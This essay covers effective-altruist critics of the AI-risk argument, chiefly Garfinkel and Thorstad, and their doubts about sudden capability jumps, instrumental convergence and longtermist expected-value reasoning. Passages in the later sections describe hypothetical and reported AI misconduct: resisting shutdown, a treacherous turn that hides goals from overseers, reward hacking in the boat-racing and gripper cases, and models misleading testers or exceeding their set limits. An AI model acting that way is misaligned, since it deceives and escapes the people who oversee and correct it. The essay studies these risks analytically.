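# Philosophers inside effective altruism who questioned the arguments for AI risk

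## The Oxford institutes, the critics and the argument they questioned

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good, and direct their money and careers accordingly. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, drew its founding ideas together. Much of the early work concerned global health. Ord showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who doesn't compare them can easily lose 99% of the possible benefit. Many people in the movement later came to believe that advanced AI threatened humanity, and that preventing a catastrophe might do more good than any health programme. Some of the most detailed doubts about that belief came from researchers at two Oxford institutes with close ties to the movement.

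The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years' funding. He told Asterisk, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that he wanted "a little space" for full-time work on big-picture questions. Anders Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute would take up a neglected topic, show that progress on it was possible, attract people to it, and hand it over once a field existed. One such topic was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and AI safety became another. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018, had a more conventionally academic brief. According to its *History of GPI*, its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied unresolved questions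 that matter to people who want to do the most good in an impartial sense, and tried to interest other academics in them. FHI closed in April 2024 and GPI in July 2025.

### The classic argument

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and according to Sandberg the chapter on AI got out of hand. It grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the published case for a civilisation-ending AI accident and found that it consisted mostly of this book and earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, plus a few shorter pieces.

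Bostrom's conclusion is more guarded than its reputation suggests. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), Gregor Betz formally reconstructs it as two claims: an explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility, and if one happens, the extinction of human civilisation is a plausible default outcome. "Default" here means what to expect if nobody takes effective precautions. The argument depends mainly on four premises.

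The argument starts by supposing that engineers build an AI good enough at AI design to produce a better version of itself. The new version is also a better designer, so the next improvement comes sooner. Jacob Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025), a podcast interview, gives the example of a first improvement that takes two months and a second that takes one. If the interval kept halving, the total time would be 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four months however many improvements there are. No physical process could follow that series forever, but it illustrates the claim that each doubling would take less time than the last, whereas under steady exponential growth each takes the same time.

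David Thorstad, the guest on that podcast, defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He doesn't think the hypothesis can be dismissed just because nobody can define intelligence. He credits the philosopher David Chalmers with pointing out that the same argument can be made about performance on a set of reasoning tests and benchmarks. Thorstad objects instead to the claim about growth.

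The speed of AI progress matters to the next claim in the argument, that one system gains decisive power. If progress were slow, competitors would field systems of similar ability and could check one another. In an intelligence explosion, a project a few months ahead might have a machine far more capable than any of its rivals' machines. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. He thought that a superintelligence with such a lead could form a singleton, which *Superintelligence* defines as a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of these arguments by Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2024), lists sophisticated misinformation, new military technology and stock market profits among the ways software could take over.

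Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that great intelligence need not bring good values, so it would not by itself make a powerful machine safe. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at finding effective means to an end. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose reply Bales and colleagues discuss, accept the thesis on that narrow reading. They object that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence, including the capacity to reflect on its goals and revise them, and that such a machine would probably not stick with an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues are unconvinced, because many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without such reflection. That seems a fair answer to the claim that reflection would make a machine safe,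 but it leaves open how probable a bad goal is. So does the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

The remaining premise, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would want the same means. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or buy computing power to search for proofs. It would also need to keep running, because it could not prove theorems if it were switched off. So even a harmless-sounding goal can give a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The claim covers only a "wide variety" of goals because there are exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing. Some of the proposed shared means are also open to dispute. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid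 improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. If he is right, AIs would have less reason to improve themselves than the argument for an intelligence explosion assumes.

These premises lead to disaster only if the designers also give the machine a goal that differs from what they want. In the usual example, which Garfinkel retells, a factory owner receives a superintelligent AI and types in "maximize paperclip production". The machine works out that the best plan is to seize the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and it is too capable for anyone to stop. Researchers made the same kind of mistake on a tiny scale in 2016, when they rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game because they assumed that points would go with winning. The program steered in circles collecting points. This example shows that designers can easily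 reward the wrong thing, but not that they would fail to notice and fix the error in a far more capable system, which the argument also requires.

Two of the four premises, rapid self-improvement and decisive power, concern what a machine could do, while orthogonality and instrumental convergence concern what goals it might have. To show that catastrophe is likely and not just conceivable, the argument's defenders have to show that the goals engineers actually instil would be dangerous. Bales and colleagues make much the same complaint when they ask defenders to look more closely at the goals future systems are likely to have.

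### How longtermism raised the stakes

Effective altruists compare charities by how much good each dollar does, so a frightening story would not have been enough to put AI near the top of their list. Much of the rest of the case came from longtermism, the view that many present choices matter most for their effect on the far future. In MacAskill's milder version, people today should treat the welfare of the distant future as one of their major moral concerns. Stronger versions put it far above every other concern.

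The reasoning goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If humanity could one day settle much of the universe, the amount of good at stake is enormous. Bostrom argued that utilitarians should care far more about lowering the risk of existential catastrophe than about settling the universe sooner. A delay would lose only a small part of so long a future, while an existential catastrophe would lose all of it.

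If *N* people will live provided humanity avoids catastrophe, an action that lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ*p* saves Δ*p* × *N* lives in expectation. Thorstad illustrates this to Haimes with a future of 10⁴⁰ people and an action that has only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of securing it, which gives 10²⁰ lives. He puts the cost of saving a life today at about $5,000, so a billion dollars would save 200,000 people. The longtermist figure would still be larger if it were divided by a hundred trillion.

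Many people suspect a trick at this point. The result comes from a feature of expected-value reasoning that philosophers call fanaticism. For any certain benefit and any probability, however tiny, there is some prize so large that one should give up the certain benefit for that chance of winning it. Thorstad concedes that fanaticism is awkward to reject. One could put a ceiling on how much value there can be, but if a world of 10 billion people is half as good as any world could get, then adding 10²⁹⁷ more people would be worth no more than the first 10 billion. Thorstad told Haimes that he was unsure where he stood on the question.

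The case for prioritizing AI risk differs from textbook cases of fanaticism because its defenders do not think the probability of catastrophe is tiny. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher whose estimate Bales and colleagues cite, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. A risk that large would alarm even someone who cared only about people now alive. Longtermism makes the case overwhelming, and a longtermist who thought Carlsmith's estimate ten or a hundred times too high could still rank AI first. Nobody has measured Δ*p*, the amount by which a particular grant or career reduces the danger. The value of *N* is also uncertain because it depends on humanity surviving every later danger, and Thorstad has built a separate objection on that point.

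Garfinkel also questioned an intuitive case for working on AI, which holds that the future matters most, that technology will transform it, and that AI will probably transform it more than other technologies. He accepted nearly all of this but denied that the conclusion follows. Electricity and the steam engine transformed the world, yet it is hard to say what an individual early in their development could have done to make the long-run result foreseeably better. He asked his audience what an Englishman in 1780 should have done if he wanted the industrial revolution to go well for people today. A longtermist needs leverage, meaning an outcome that could go either way and will last once settled, and a large change doesn't guarantee that.

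### Garfinkel, Thorstad and MacAskill

Garfinkel was a researcher in the Governance of AI Program, which FHI launched in 2017, and he gave his talk at the movement's London conference in 2018. Besides accidents, he examined two reasons for a longtermist to work on AI. The first was that AI might cause a great-power war, which he thought plausible and badly under-researched, though he doubted that a mid-sized war would affect the very long run. The second was that early decisions about AI might permanently lock in some arrangement, but he saw few precedents for choices that lasted many centuries and whose effects anyone could have judged in advance. He found the published case on accidents "not decisive", and warned that he was not a technical researcher.

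He was still "fairly optimistic" about AI safety work. No cause he knew of offered high assurance of long-term impact, so plausible routes to impact were enough to put AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas". He also thought both fields were extraordinarily neglected, with probably fewer than a hundred people in the world working on them with the very long term in view. But he objected to the movement's confidence. He thought that how much it committed to AI should depend on how strong the arguments were, and that hardly anyone had checked them.

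Thorstad goes considerably further. *David Thorstad CV* lists a Harvard doctorate in May 2020, a research fellowship at GPI from that July until August 2023, and then an assistant professorship in philosophy at Vanderbilt University. He told Haimes that longtermism was at first "mostly a job". He came to doubt the singularity hypothesis, the high estimates of existential risk that circulate in the movement, and the stronger forms of longtermism. He would like donors to move money from existential risk towards problems such as poverty and disease.

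His starting points are nonetheless close to those of the people he criticises. He accepts, or is sympathetic to, consequentialism (the view that whether an act is right depends on its results), totalism (the view that a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains) and maximising expected value. He also agrees that the future matters, but disputes that improving the far future is the most important thing to do now.

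MacAskill is an unusual critic because he helped found the movement and is one of longtermism's chief advocates. He worked at GPI, wrote the longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and made the case for strong longtermism in a paper with Hilary Greaves, GPI's former director. Many longtermists believe that the present is among the most influential times there will ever be, in large part because they expect transformative AI soon. MacAskill's 2022 essay *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* questions that belief, and even someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can take his doubt seriously. If later generations will have better opportunities, there is a case for saving money and building knowledge for them instead of spending now.

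Critics who concede so much are useful because their objections are hard to dismiss. Someone who believes that we owe little to people not yet born can reject longtermism at the first step, without asking whether an AI could improve itself explosively. That won't trouble committed longtermists, who already knew that their ethics was controversial. Thorstad dislikes objections that claim to find a single fatal flaw, because they must rest on a very strong premise. He prefers to combine modest objections that most people could accept. When he grants the expected-value calculation and then disputes a number in it, defenders cannot reply that he has failed to appreciate expected value. Garfinkel's 2018 talk was useful in a similar way. Many AI researchers dismissed the accident scenario at the time, but he knew of very few who had written out, point by point, where it went wrong.

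The method leaves premises that the critics share with the movement largely untested, so their acceptance of totalism, for example, is no evidence that totalism is true. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, was also FHI's most important one, with a grant of £13.3 million in 2018, and Thorstad has said that his postdoctoral post was paid for mainly by effective altruists. Such funding would more naturally tempt a researcher to agree with the movement than to attack it, which counts somewhat in the critics' favour, though it may also have kept harsher critics from applying.

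## Garfinkel's objections to the classic accident scenario

When Ben Garfinkel gave his London talk in 2018, AI accounted for only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants, and most effective altruists surveyed did not rank it as the top cause. But the movement's careers advisers were promoting it, and more people were moving into AI than into most other causes. Garfinkel thought it was a good time to ask how the movement had become interested in AI and whether the original reasons still held.

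He answered at much greater length in an interview with Howie Lempel on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. The interview was published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Soon afterwards, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel took questions from readers on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and several of them pressed him hard.

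### Importance without leverage

In Garfinkel's talk, an Englishman in 1780 knows that industry will transform the world but has no idea what to do about it. Lempel asked what an effective altruist in the Englishman's position might have tried. Garfinkel suggested helping inventions spread, speeding up economic growth, or backing whichever country seemed best to lead, but he wasn't confident in any of these. England did lead, but its dominance had faded two hundred years later.

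Farming is an even harder case, and Garfinkel could explain why nobody was able to steer its spread. Early societies had divergent interests and little ability to coerce one another or make credible promises. Farming gave a group an edge over its neighbours, so the neighbours had to adopt it or lose influence. It spread even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred hunting and gathering. Under such competition, what any one group wants makes little difference to the outcome.

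A forum reader named Elliot suggested that the comparison depends on the assumption that AI develops slowly. If the first highly capable system were more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its design would have a huge effect on the future. Garfinkel agreed, and added that values and institutions might also be more stable once AI did most of the work and people had stepped back. The history of technology is therefore not enough to determine whether people today have leverage over AI, because that depends heavily on how suddenly powerful AI arrives. Sudden arrival was also the part of the accident scenario that Garfinkel disputed most.

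Someone who liked the talk raised a different objection, that large stakes can make up for not knowing whether one's actions will help or harm. This holds only if one's guess is better than chance. Suppose an action has probability *p* of improving the future by an amount *S*, and otherwise makes it worse by the same amount. Its expected value is (2*p* − 1) × *S*. If *p* is 0.51, that is 2% of *S*, which could be enormous, but if *p* is 0.5, it is zero however large *S* is. Garfinkel doubted whether the Englishman could have foreseen which of his actions would help, and so whether he could have got *p* above one half.

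Garfinkel's talk had also considered war as a reason to work on AI, and in the interview he explained how AI might cause a war. Two nuclear powers deter each other as long as each is confident it could strike back after an attack. AI that located hidden missiles, or underwater drones that tracked submarines, might destroy that confidence. Autonomous weapons might also escalate a crisis before any human could intervene. But Garfinkel was unsure whether someone who wanted to prevent war should work on AI. Hypersonic missiles, which are very hard to shoot down, might be just as destabilising over the next couple of decades. Relations between the United States and China, or the choice of an American president, might matter more than either.

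He had already told his London audience that few choices stay locked in for many centuries, and he gave Lempel some examples. The American constitution has shaped politics for more than two centuries. Confucianism has lasted far longer, although he assumed that people now interpret it very differently. States, he said, seem to have "some sort of half-life", and ancient Egypt, a dominant power for thousands of years, has little influence today. AI might be different if people wrote their values and institutions into software and stopped running things themselves, since code could be harder to change than a government. But if that handover is a long way off, it isn't clear why decisions made now should last until then.

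Most of the interview was about accidents. Garfinkel concentrated on the classic argument partly because Bostrom had worked it out in the most detail, and partly because it had drawn so many people into the field. He was one of them, having first become interested in AI through *Superintelligence*. When he reread the book, it bothered him how little the argument had to do with AI as engineers now build it. The book spends more than a hundred pages on one disaster scenario and, as he recalled, about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a score for its behaviour and adjusts itself to raise the score.

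By 2020, Garfinkel also gave more weight to the views of people who simply found the argument implausible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, has said that engineers have strong incentives to stop bridges falling down and that the same should hold for AI. Garfinkel used to set such remarks aside because they didn't show where the argument failed. He explained his change of mind with Zeno's paradox, an ancient argument that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that the conclusion was false, but nobody could say clearly what was wrong with the reasoning until about 1900, because the necessary mathematical concepts did not exist. Our concepts of "intelligence" and "goals" may be similarly inadequate, so an argument that relies on them could be wrong in a way nobody can yet explain.

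That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't identify a mistake. Garfinkel thought a published rebuttal should do more than that, and he then made three objections to specific steps.

### The brain in a box

Most presentations of the classic argument start from what Garfinkel calls the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. For years AI does narrow jobs such as recognising images, and the world doesn't change much. Then, over a day or perhaps a month, a single system appears that is about as good as a person at nearly every mental task. Garfinkel objected to the assumption that such a system would arrive so abruptly. As far as he could remember, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed at length how the system might then improve itself into something far more capable, but contained no direct argument for its sudden arrival.

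Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI would progress gradually, taking over more tasks each year while individual systems slowly became more general. Chip-making, for example, involves many jobs, from designing circuits to building factories, and they need not all be automated in the same year. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it might already be far better than people at most of those things, and it would exist alongside many other powerful systems. Eric Drexler, a colleague at FHI, had gone further in *Reframing Superintelligence*. As Garfinkel understood him, very general systems might never matter much, because specialised ones tend to perform better, just as specialised workers do on an assembly line.

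If progress were smooth, people would have a better chance of preparing. They could extrapolate from trends, as they do with computer chips, which don't become 10,000 times faster overnight. Systems with serious faults would cause minor accidents before anyone built one that could cause a catastrophe. Engineers could test safety techniques on weak systems and adjust them for stronger ones. They would also have AI tools for inspecting other AI, which people thinking about how to control a superintelligence today don't have. Garfinkel admitted that none of this guarantees a good response. Governments have seen climate change coming for decades and still haven't dealt with it, although he thought the warning had left the world much better off.

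Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10%, though he said the number was somewhat made up. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that technological change would some day become radically faster than it is now and, if it did, less than a 5% chance that the shift would take two years or less.

One argument for a jump came from evolution. Relatively few generations separate ancestors who could barely make tools from people who have been to the Moon, so a similarly small change in AI might have similarly large effects. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued that a single insight might be enough. Others thought everything depended on computing power, and that computers would soon match the brain. Garfinkel answered that AI, like most technologies, had so far advanced through piecemeal improvements and gradually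 cheaper computing. He knew of nothing longer than a page that developed the argument from evolution in detail, and said a careful comparison of human evolution with AI development was most likely to change his mind.

Garfinkel had already heard the complaint that he was giving arguments less weight because they had not been written up. The complaint is fair, since an unpublished argument may be sound. But he was asking how much money and how many careers the movement should commit, and outsiders can't easily check an argument they can't read.

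Elliot questioned whether smoother progress would help, since a group only a few months ahead could put its general system in charge of many narrow ones, and that combination might be far more powerful than the same tools under human control. Garfinkel wasn't sure how uneven progress would have to be for one group to get far ahead, but he thought smoother progress made such a scenario harder to construct. Elliot also doubted that several dangerous systems would hold each other in check, and Garfinkel agreed, writing that endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out. He valued gradual progress because it would give people a chance to see things go wrong on a small scale and learn from it.

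So Garfinkel's objection depends not only on gradual progress but also on his assumption that companies would use AI of every intermediate strength throughout the economy while they developed stronger versions. A laboratory could instead improve a system step by step in private, and the world might first learn of it when it escaped, already superintelligent. Progress would have been smooth, but there would have been no small public failures to learn from. To the extent that companies keep their best systems to themselves, outsiders get less warning than he expected.

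### How a machine gets its goals

Garfinkel accepts that a system could pursue almost any goal intelligently, so he rejects the popular retort to the paperclip story that a truly intelligent machine would know better. He disputes the picture of AI development that often comes with the orthogonality thesis, in which one group of engineers makes machines more capable while another works on what goals to give them, and the second group has to finish before the first builds a superintelligence. The paperclip story fits this picture, since the factory owner receives a finished machine that only needs a goal.

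Machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples or feedback instead of writing out its rules, mostly works the other way round. Garfinkel pointed out in 2018 that researchers begin with a goal, or some means of giving feedback, and the system becomes capable as they train it. At first, a reinforcement learning program behaves almost at random, and it makes no sense to say that it is trying to do anything. With more feedback, it gets better at the task and also starts to look as if it is trying to do it. The same is true of older technology, such as a thermostat. Its metal strip bends as the room warms and cuts off the current, so a single part both gives the device its "goal" of a steady temperature and enables it to reach that goal.

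The classic stories also stress how hard it is to state human preferences precisely. Garfinkel replied that nobody can state precisely what makes a pattern of pixels a face, or how to fly a helicopter, yet engineers have trained machines to do both. He saw no clear reason why human preferences should be uniquely difficult to learn. These examples are good evidence that a machine can learn something its designers can't define, but weaker evidence about what it will do with that knowledge. A face-recognition program doesn't use what it learns for anything beyond its task, whereas an advanced AI might form an accurate picture of what people want and still pursue something else.

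He illustrated the link between goals and abilities to Lempel with a house-cleaning robot. Suppose the designers base its reward function, the line of code that determines the robot's score, on how little dust remains. In simulation, the robot would soon be throwing away valuable objects because they were dusty and ripping open cushions to get at the dust inside. Adding conditions wouldn't help much, because no simple line of code captures which things belong in the bin. The designers would need another method, such as having people rate the robot's behaviour or having the robot learn from watching a human cleaner. Researchers on alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue what people actually want) are trying to develop these same methods. Until the methods work, nobody has a robot worth selling, so the classic picture's deadline for solving alignment matters much less.

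Garfinkel acknowledged a gap in this argument. A bad plan for a city, unlike a ripped cushion, might look sensible for years. Alignment methods could become good enough that an AI city planner seems to do roughly what a human planner would, while its aims still differ from what people want in ways too subtle to notice. He called this an "unhappy valley". Elliot thought this was just the classic worry that a system might seem well behaved throughout training and misbehave only once it became powerful.

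Another reader argued that Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. If the same process produces a system's goals and its abilities, designers might know exactly what goal they want but be unable to instil it, because the only process that produces a capable system also gives it the wrong goals. Garfinkel accepted the point and said the podcast had treated the issue very cursorily. He wasn't too worried, because he thought companies have strong commercial reasons to move beyond hand-written reward functions and no sane person would knowingly deploy a paperclip maximiser. He described two ways humanity could die out because alignment methods came too late. A state might build such a system as a doomsday weapon to deter its enemies, or the technology might spread until it reached a group that wanted to destroy the world. He considered both unlikely.

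This reply works better against a recognisable paperclip maximiser than against a system whose faults are profitable. One reader gave the example of software that recommends posts, places advertisements or trades shares. The companies that build it may profit from ignoring the interests of users or other investors, so commercial pressure wouldn't necessarily push them to fix the problem.

Language models have since provided a better test than cleaning robots. Garfinkel had told Lempel that a system trained on people's responses to requests, or on their ratings of its own responses, would presumably learn to interpret requests sensibly, because its trainers would reward that. Companies have trained chatbots in much this way, and a chatbot asked to help a paperclip factory produce more gives ordinary business advice. Garfinkel was right on that narrow question, and stories in which a machine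 causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally now look like a poor guide to how AI goes wrong.

### Counting possible machines

Some presentations of the classic argument go almost straight from instrumental convergence to disaster. The reasoning is that if most goals would give a very capable system a reason to seek power, and engineers will one day build such systems, then they will probably build one that seeks power.

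Lempel and colleagues record Garfinkel's reply that the proportion of possible designs with some feature is a poor guide to the design engineers will choose. If an aeroplane has 50 windows, each open or shut, there are 2⁵⁰ possible arrangements, more than a thousand trillion, and only one has every window shut. Yet passengers can safely expect to find them all shut. Similarly, most possible preferences about the matter in a room would involve tearing the furniture apart, because there are many more ways for things to be in pieces than intact, but evolution produced human beings without such preferences. To predict a technology, one has to examine whether the process that produces it favours harmless designs.

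Garfinkel expected engineers to see early signs of trouble and to shape an AI system's goals and abilities together. Lempel asked whether goals that were slightly wrong might be as bad as goals that were very wrong. Garfinkel doubted it. Training works by making small changes to a network's internal numbers and keeping those that help, which would not work if a small change usually produced wildly different behaviour. A system that kills people for their atoms would be very far from what its designers intended. He accepted, however, that a system can behave very differently in surroundings unlike those of its training.

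This is a good reply to the counting argument, but how reassuring it is depends on how well engineers can check what they are choosing. They can't look at a neural network and see its goals the way they can see whether a window is shut. Instead, they select for good behaviour in the situations they test, and several different goals might produce that behaviour.

A reader called Ofer thought that the classic arguments did apply to modern AI, because a reinforcement learning system tries to maximise its total reward, which is very close to the kind of agent that Bostrom describes. He asked Garfinkel to imagine Facebook's system for choosing posts, trained to keep users engaged and then scaled up without limit. Garfinkel agreed that instrumental convergence could be stated for such systems, but he thought that this alone was only weak evidence for doom. He argued that if the reward were the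 length of a browsing session, the system would have no long-term objectives. To learn how to manipulate the outside world, it would also have to try many strange actions that earned no reward, and someone would notice. Ofer replied that a company cares whether its users come back next month, so it would have strong reason to train for the long term. He also thought that a sufficiently intelligent system wouldn't misbehave where anyone could see it.

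### Deception and early warning

Ofer's second point was about what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. A system whose goals conflict with those of its makers has a reason to hide the conflict, because they would shut it down or change it if they knew. It therefore behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If that happened, the early warnings Garfinkel relied on would never come.

By 2020 there was also a newer account of how a system might come to have such goals. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, called it mesa-optimisation. They compared training to evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes, yet people ended up with many goals of their own and use contraception. Training might likewise produce an AI with goals that match the rewarded behaviour in training but diverge from it later. Garfinkel said he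 didn't properly understand the idea, which had first appeared in a full paper only months before he and Lempel began recording. He offered an explanation of the human case that might not apply to AI. Our ancestors couldn't have had the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A machine that did understand what its trainers wanted might, with enough training in varied conditions, adopt that as its goal. One reader of the thread, who considered mesa-optimisation the best current argument for alignment risk, conceded that nobody had yet made a crisp case for it.

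His main answer to all of this was that deception would fail before it succeeded. Lempel suggested that systems might not start lying until they were confident of getting away with it. Garfinkel replied that even if they got away with it 90% of the time, people would catch some of them, provided there were enough systems. The arithmetic supports him if the attempts are independent. If 50 systems each try to deceive their makers once, with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. But copies of one model, trained and tested in the same way, might all succeed or all fail.

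Garfinkel had a small example of deception. A robotic gripper trained in simulation learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This deceived people in the sense that it gave them a false impression. But the gripper had only found a position that scored well, which is far from modeling its overseers and waiting for an opportunity to act against them.

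Much more capable systems have since provided more relevant evidence. Developers have caught language models misleading the people who test them, and models working as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have exceeded the limits their developers set. These failures count against the hope that a system which understands instructions will reliably follow them. But they also fit Garfinkel's forecast. He expected to see "failed or non-catastrophic acts of deception" before anything worse, while the classic scenario has no obvious place for a long series of minor public failures.

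The other half of Garfinkel's argument, that people would respond to failures, remains unsettled. He thought they wouldn't continue with systems that kept failing in the same alarming way. Some companies have held models back, but most have also gone on to train stronger ones. Competition gives them a reason to fix whatever puts customers off, but a much weaker reason to wait until they understand the cause. It is also impossible to tell from the known failures how many others went unnoticed.

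### How likely, and how much to spend

Garfinkel told Lempel that his estimate of the probability of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold since he first read *Superintelligence*. In the thread he put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. He thought this was at the low end for people who worked on long-term AI safety and governance, but not uniquely low. A reader inferred that he had started between 1% and 10%, and noted that the top of that range matched Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. Garfinkel said this was the only one of Ord's estimates he meaningfully disagreed with.

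Very little of Garfinkel's remaining probability came from the classic argument. Lempel asked him how much would change if he learned that nothing in *Superintelligence* on the subject was worth writing about any more, and Garfinkel said not much. His concern rested on the simpler argument that AI already has safety problems, future systems will probably be extremely powerful, and the damage may grow with their power. He compared his position to that of a mathematician who finds a false assumption and missing steps in a published proof. The theorem may still be true, and somebody may repair the proof, but until then nobody should treat the matter as settled.

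In the thread, he conceded more to the defenders. He thought orthogonality and instrumental convergence were correct but "not nearly sufficient" to establish a high level of risk, and he regretted not having stressed this more. A reader named Sammy suggested that the old theses were a vague first picture and that later writers had added the missing detail. Garfinkel accepted much of this but made an exception for the claim that progress will be sudden and concentrated in one place, because if that claim is false, the classic argument has a mistaken premise rather than a missing detail.

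Garfinkel was happy for people with a background in machine learning to go into alignment research. But he was uncomfortable with telling someone who was drawn to biology, and leaning towards work on pandemics, to switch to AI because it mattered much more. Millions of dollars and many careers were moving into the field, and he wouldn't have wanted to justify that with a few recent blog posts. He asked how people would feel if the case for climate change rested on some blog posts and one book that many people had moved away from.

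After the recording, Garfinkel worried that this sounded like a call for less spending, so he added a coda about the 2017 animated film *The Boss Baby*. He believed that making and marketing it had cost considerably more than had ever been spent on AI safety and governance research aimed at the long term. His doubts concerned how AI compared with the best alternatives, such as preventing pandemics or nuclear war. He thought it would be hard to argue that society as a whole should give the field less than "five Boss Babies worth of funding and effort".

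Garfinkel thought it at least plausible that safety researchers would do the most good by concentrating on scenarios close to the brain in a box, even if a sudden jump is unlikely. He reasoned that technical research can solve a technical problem, whereas avoiding war or a bad political settlement might require stronger international institutions than have ever existed. He was uneasy about this idea and didn't claim to have worked it out.

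By May 2023 chatbots had made AI risk a public issue, and the podcast Hear This Idea (2023) invited Garfinkel back to discuss how his views had changed. Its hosts still described him as someone who took existential risk from AI seriously and freely criticised many of the arguments for it.

### The shortage of critics and justification drift

One admirer of the 2018 talk concluded from it that the field had no good critics. Prominent machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments so obviously misguided that they saw no point in answering them in detail. Others in the same discussion thought that sceptics and believers started from premises too different for a useful exchange. A writer who had doubts about AI doom complained instead that it was frustratingly hard to get anyone to criticise the sceptics' arguments.

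Wei Dai, who had written about AI risk for years, objected in the forum thread to any suggestion that nobody had noticed the problems before, and linked to his own posts. Garfinkel hadn't meant to suggest that. He had told Lempel that Robin Hanson, the researcher Katja Grace and the essayist Brian Tomasik had made similar points earlier without much effect, though he wasn't sure why. His best guess was that people who spotted a gap in the argument kept quiet because they assumed an expert had already filled it, perhaps in a private document, and that others took their silence to mean the argument had survived close scrutiny.

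Garfinkel's own objections were spread, less than ideally, over a talk, some slides, a draft and a 158-minute interview. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* announced 80 minutes of video in response, and noted that a podcast is less suited to close criticism than a formal article.

In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel also described "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest change. He compared it to a car's "check engine light" because it might be a sign of motivated reasoning, and should at least make people more self-critical. He had particular reason to worry about effective altruists, because AI is more fun to talk about than most causes and an interest in it had become part of the movement's culture. They also couldn't rely on results to correct a mistake, because nobody will know for a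 very long time whether an attempt to improve the far future has worked.

The admirer who had complained about the lack of critics thought the warning was apt. They noted that the case for the outlook of Yudkowsky's institute increasingly relied on mesa-optimisation and on the strange errors that image-recognition programs make when someone slightly alters a picture. They considered these arguments quite good but far from conclusive.

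A belief isn't discredited just because people's reasons for it have changed. Doctors have often kept a treatment after learning that it works for a different reason from the one they first gave. But people's confidence should fall when an old argument fails, and recover only as far as the new arguments warrant. Garfinkel still regarded AI as a priority after the argument that had brought him to it stopped convincing him, but he also cut his estimate of the danger to about a tenth of what it had been and published the new figure. He told Lempel that he had become more concerned about other ways in which AI could affect the long-term future, but not enough to make up for the drop.

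## The case against an intelligence explosion

Garfinkel mostly doubted that a highly capable AI would appear suddenly. Thorstad's GPI working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) questioned the next step in the classic argument, in which such a system repeatedly redesigns itself, becomes a better designer each time, and soon far surpasses humans. The peer-reviewed journal *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version in May 2024.

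He explained on Haimes's podcast, Into AI Safety, why he chose to target the singularity hypothesis. Around 2021 he wanted to answer the more extreme worries about AI, but people kept asking him to respond to forum posts, blog posts and chat threads, and he wanted to engage with work that met academic standards. Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers had both defended the hypothesis at length, which gave him substantial arguments to answer, though he thought it was already losing some of its popularity.

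The journal version of Thorstad's paper is more cautious than the working paper. In 2022 he called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible" and said that readers should place "very low credence" in it. Thorstad (2024) called the assumptions "undersupported" and asked only for "low credence". He still wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, but added that others might disagree. To call the assumptions undersupported, he needs to show only that their defenders have argued for them badly, without the evidence against them that "implausible" would require.

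### What has to grow, and how fast

Thorstad takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from an anthology that Amnon Eden and colleagues edited in 2012. Such a hypothesis is the claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will cause a break in human history. In the version Thorstad examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which they raise by improving themselves. After the break, people's fate would depend largely on how they interact with the machines.

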